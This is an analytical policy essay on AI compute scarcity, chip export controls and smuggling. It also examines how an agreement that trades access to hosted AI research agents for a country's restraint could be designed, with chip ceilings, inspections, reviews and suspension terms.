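Smuggled chips leave few records, so their number is much harder to establish. Barnett points out that this also makes them hard for governments to find through financial and supply-chain data. US officials said the new license requirement covered the five countries because the risk of diversion there was higher than normal. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

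According to the formula, a tenfold shortfall at 3x a year would last 23 months instead of 25 if the country smuggled in enough chips to raise its compute by 10% a year. Smuggling on that scale hardly changes fixed scarcity. To shorten the wait to 18 months, smugglers would have to increase the country's compute by more than half every year, which would take about 95,000 chips in the first year.

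Domestic production is the only source of chips that another government can't simply cut off. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it expects Chinese chips to replace them eventually, or that it will accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. We can't infer from either explanation how many chips China can make. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Chinese production as behind, but more likely to catch up over longer periods.

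US rules also affect chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories handling advanced chips for designers without US approval now have fewer ways to show that export controls don't cover those chips. Most other countries won't be able to make their own AI chips for years. A handful of plants produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

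### What keeps compute scarce

Relative scarcity lasts mainly because compute at the frontier keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a recipient that doubled its compute every year would still fall further behind by a factor of 2.5 each year. New export limits can also widen the gap. Nvidia's order backlog is so long that it expects no loss of revenue from the November rule, so chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will go to other buyers, including frontier labs.

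Shortages of parts affect fixed and relative scarcity differently. Few suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, or the lithography machines that print the chips' smallest features. When these run short, recipients with less money or weaker ties to chipmakers wait longest, which keeps their c low and prolongs fixed scarcity. But shortages slow the frontier too, since it needs the most new chips, so they can stop the compute gap from growing.

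Limited power has similar effects. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 840 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A country that suddenly got that many might need a year or more to find sites with enough power to run them. The frontier labs need far more power than that, and any delay in their construction helps recipients catch up.

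Growth in frontier compute may slow. In the spending plans that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. A slowdown would stop relative scarcity from getting worse. But if efficiency research depends on experiment compute, the slowdown would also lower e for everybody, so fixed scarcity would last longer.

### Several years or about one

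Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in April 2026 that the gap between the US and China was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The November rule and the end of Nvidia's shipments make that forecast look more likely to be right. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to large amounts of compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

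Barnett expects compute limits to become less effective as algorithms improve, and classifies that progress as almost impossible to reverse. He writes that in the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. He gives no date for this.

Ho and Barnett could both be right, because Ho means relative scarcity and Barnett means fixed scarcity. A provider that wants to keep its lead can probably rely on scarce compute for two or three years. If the provider is instead worried about others reaching a fixed capability, it can expect a tenfold compute shortfall to last one or two years if they don't have access to agents, and less time if they do.

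Long forecasts also assume stable policy, but US policy on H200 exports has changed quickly. The government denied export licenses by default until January 2026, when it began reviewing applications case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who described pressure from the head of BIS to speed up approvals. The November rule then tightened controls on rented chips. A five-year agreement would have to survive several such reversals, any of which could multiply a recipient's compute within months.

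The shorter estimates deserve more weight in planning, because underestimating efficiency gains is more dangerous than overestimating them. A provider that assumes gains of 10x a year when the true rate is 3x tightens its safeguards about a year too early. If it assumes 3x and the true rate is 10x, the recipient can train the dangerous model about a year before the provider expects it.

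## What an access-for-restraint agreement would have to contain

A forecast that is wrong by a year does less harm if the agreement lets both sides correct it. But proposals to trade AI benefits for restraint have so far dealt mostly with what each side would give.

### What the proposals offer and ask

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), one of the fullest proposals, is modeled on nuclear diplomacy. It suggests that members of a US-led group regulate frontier AI at home and help keep dangerous systems away from nonmembers. In return, poorer members could choose subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, or cash. Chips serve mainly as a threat, because a member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might defect and keep what it received, such as chips or model weights. Hosted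 research agents avoid part of this problem, since the weights stay with the provider.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) instead wants the US to support useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries feel less need for frontier compute of their own.

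Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* comes closest to this kind of agreement. In its version, the US would offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Even a country that can do most things with open models may want the best models for a few purposes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already suggested offering access to safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

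GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds, and suggests starting with low-risk forms. Sharing money can carry risk too, because a country that can import chips freely can spend it on compute. Agents for a thousand researchers might cost $600 million a year, which would buy about 20,000 chips at $30,000 each.

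A stricter agreement would limit AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available. A provider in such a coalition could hardly offer research agents as a reward, because the agents speed up the work that the coalition wants to slow down.

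### What governments have done

The US has begun to ration access to frontier models, but it hasn't asked for limits on AI development in return. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*). The government lifted the controls at the end of June, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026, reposting Axios).

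While the models were off, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to them. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that the partners could be countries or companies and could use the models to strengthen their cyber defenses. In October the White House dropped a ban on British officials testing advanced US models, according to press reports cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to cyber-defense models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* mentions no promise of restraint by NATO.

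Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, also connects access with security. Its founding declaration, quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, promises to try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. On November 15 the US and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and proposed five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain security, but none on limiting AI development.

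An agreement with China looks less likely. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump told other leaders the same day that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

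### What access is worth under each view

If scarce compute caps the gain, the provider gives up little by offering research agents and should put most of its effort into limiting chips. But the recipient can also work out how little it would gain from the agents. In the crowded lab, at a σ of 0.7, ten times the labor makes research 1.6 times as fast, the same speedup as doubling the chips. A country that expects to double its chips within a year would gain little by giving up the added chips for agents. The provider would have to add something else, such as money or access for hospitals and businesses.

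Access is worth much more if agents also make scarce chips more productive. With a compute multiplier of 2.3 and ten times the labor, the crowded lab gains as much as it would from about 6.4 times the chips. Offering that kind of access might persuade the country to accept a ceiling, but the provider would then need to limit the use of agents for AI research.

A cap on tokens could do some of this. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month on cyber defense. In the earlier example, a thousand researchers using agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher would use that many in under three hours, if the count includes text that the agents reread. A cap could therefore allow some civilian and defensive uses while ruling out research on that scale. But it wouldn't stop a small team from using its allowance on one important problem, and a country with heavy civilian use could hide research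 within that use.

If the compute gap decides who is ahead, a provider that cares only about its lead can share its agents fairly freely, as long as its own compute keeps growing. A dangerous capability still needs its own limit, such as a maximum size for training runs that falls as algorithms improve. O'Keefe proposes testing frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment. An agreement aimed at a fixed capability threshold would need to test earlier, during training, because a government could steal or misuse a finished model without deploying it publicly.

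The provider has to choose terms before it knows which view is right. I would plan for the second, because the provider can relax the limits on research later if they prove too cautious, but it can't take back research the country has already done.

### Two years with access, or less

Suppose the provider and the country sign a two-year agreement. The country has the tenfold compute shortfall from the earlier example, gets no new chips, and makes efficiency gains of 3x a year. Without agents, it would need about 25 months before it could train the dangerous model, so scarce compute alone would prevent the training until about a month after the agreement ended.

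With an uplift of 1.6x, the country does 1.6 months of work in each month of access, which brings that date forward by 0.6 months. At 3.2x, each month of access brings it forward by 2.2 months. The table gives the number of months from signing until the country could start the training run.

| Provider ends access after | Uplift of 1.6x | Uplift of 3.2x |
|---|---|---|
| No access at all | 25 | 25 |
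| 3 months | 23 | 19 |
| 6 months | 22 | 12 |
| 12 months | 18 | 8 |
| Never | 16 | 8 |

At an uplift of 1.6x, if the provider discovers a violation after a year and cuts off the agents that day, the country is six months from being able to start the run, compared with 13 months if it had never had access. The cutoff delays the country by about two months compared with letting it keep the agents. At 3.2x, a yearly inspection would come four months after the country could have started the run.

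If half of the efficiency gains come from elsewhere, a month of access at 1.6x brings the date forward by only 0.3 months. The country would also have to break the agreement to train the model, so access alone doesn't cause the danger. But access does shorten the time the provider has to respond if the agreement fails.

### A ceiling on chips

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors need to know how many chips the country has, what kind and where they are. Small errors matter if the country puts all its undeclared chips into one training run. In the earlier budget, final training runs get 26,000 of the country's 174,000 chips. If inspectors missed another 17,400 chips, a tenth of the declared total, and the country linked them to the 26,000, its largest run could use 67% more compute. With efficiency improving 3x a year, it would otherwise take more than five months to get an equivalent gain.

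To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. O'Keefe mentions proposals for hardware that would verify this without revealing much else, but nobody knows yet how well it would work if a government were determined to cheat.

The country could object that inspectors would see its companies' secrets, and that a ceiling on all chips would also limit hospitals, banks and public services. It might propose counting only large linked clusters toward the ceiling. That would still limit large training runs but exempt small clusters, which suit the experiments that agents currently do best.

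### Compute that the country doesn't own

A limit on the chips a country owns fails if the country can rent as many as it likes elsewhere. Inspectors would need cloud companies' records and would have to identify who is behind each account. The US rule of November 2026 leaves a gap because, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, its license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with headquarters in the US. An agreement would need a separate rule for counting any chips that these companies rent out in those five countries.

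AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* favors renting other countries chips in US data centers over exporting the chips. Renting would make it easier for the provider's government to count the chips and turn them off. But chips that run the country's experiments ease its compute scarcity wherever they are, so rented chips should count toward the ceiling for as long as the rental lasts.

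A limit is harder to design when the agents are hosted. In the earlier budget, if another party hosts both the agents and public use, the country's experiment compute rises from 73,000 chips to 148,000, though it owns no more chips than before. A ceiling of 174,000 chips wouldn't prevent this, but the agreement could limit the country to a combined 99,000 chips for experiments and training, the number it used for both when it ran everything itself.

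The country would object that this takes back part of what the provider offered. It would also have reason to distrust the count, because the provider keeps the records of hosted use. An independent auditor could address this by checking the totals without reading the requests.

### Reviews that follow the measurements

A limit that is safe when the two sides sign can become unsafe within months. The agreement could require a review whenever measured efficiency gains have halved the country's compute shortfall. If efficiency grows 3x a year, halving the shortfall takes about 7.6 months without agents and 4.7 months with a 1.6x uplift from agents. If it grows 10x a year, halving takes 3.6 months without agents. An annual review would be too slow in all these cases.

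To measure the gains, inspectors could have a neutral laboratory train a reference model with the country's current methods and record how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on a test. The laboratory would have to keep the test secret so nobody could tune a model to it, and train models of several sizes, since some improvements help only in larger runs. The country would have to hand over its best methods, but it could hold some back to make its progress look slower.

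The compute multiplier is easier to track because the provider can test its own agents on secret research tasks. It has recently been doubling about every three months, so a review at every doubling would mean almost constant negotiation. The agreement could instead name a particular model and require both sides to agree before the provider replaces it. The country would then know what it was getting, but it might soon be able to run an equally good open model.

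A recipient could fairly object to reviews that only tighten its limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals envision an eventual end to the limits, but that how to weaken or end them has received little attention. Reviews could raise the limits if, for example, defenses against a dangerous capability improved enough to make it less of a threat. The recipient would want the agreement to specify the test for raising them, because otherwise the provider could always say it wasn't satisfied.

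### Suspension

The two sides would also have to agree on what justifies suspension. Obvious grounds are undeclared chips, a training run above the limit and a refusal to admit inspectors. For each, inspectors would need evidence they could show others without exposing their sources or the country's secrets.

The country would want a warning and a hearing before it lost access. In the example, if the uplift is 1.6x, the provider would lose about 18 days of its remaining time by giving a month's notice, which seems a small loss for a rule that makes the offer more credible. At 3.2x, it would lose more than two months. In that case, the provider could suspend access for AI research immediately and leave civilian services running until the hearing.

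Ending access won't restore the original delay if the country has already used the agents for a year. If they speed up research by 1.6x, the country gains seven extra months of research in that year, which makes its algorithms roughly 1.9 times as efficient as they would have been. To offset that gain, the agreement would have to cut the compute the country can use for a single run by almost half. A suspension clause therefore needs to cover chips as well as agents.

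The provider can't enforce that part from its own data centers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. Inspectors would have to verify that every large cluster depended on the keys. The country might accept this arrangement if it also held a key to the provider's infrastructure, but a provider that was far ahead would give up a lot by agreeing.

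### Why a recipient might refuse

Access can bring large benefits outside AI research. Before the June shutdown, organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. A country that signed an agreement to get benefits like these would depend on a provider that could take them away.

The countries that lost access in June had broken no agreement. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues in *The Moonshot* that US officials hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. This seriously weakens any promise of assured access, because a recipient could keep its side of the agreement and still lose the agents in a dispute between the provider and the provider's government. According to Stanford FSI, countries' own leverage over the US will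 matter more if they don't trust American assurances.

Forethought suggests that middle powers, countries with substantial resources but less power than the US or China, could get such leverage by hosting secure data centers for AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke its promise would then risk losing part of its own capacity. Hosting would also put chips within reach of a government that is supposed to stay short of them, so inspectors would have to count the chips and make sure the government couldn't seize them.

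Many governments also want to build their own capacity. In consultations described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A deal that gives a country excellent agents but stops it from adding chips would work against that goal. If the provider's compute grows fourfold a year in the meantime, the country will be in a far weaker position when it next negotiates.

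A country might also ask why only the recipient should hold back. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. An agreement that restrains only the recipient would not stop the provider from developing it.

Refusal is expensive, though. Leicht wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models together, and Reed puts the cost at around $500 billion over four years. Few countries could pay for a large share of that. O'Keefe expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions, which might be enough for a country that mainly wants useful applications.

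The provider may therefore find it easiest to sign up countries that were never going to build dangerous models, since they give up little by promising not to. The countries whose restraint matters most have better alternatives, and they can refuse to sign until they are offered chips.
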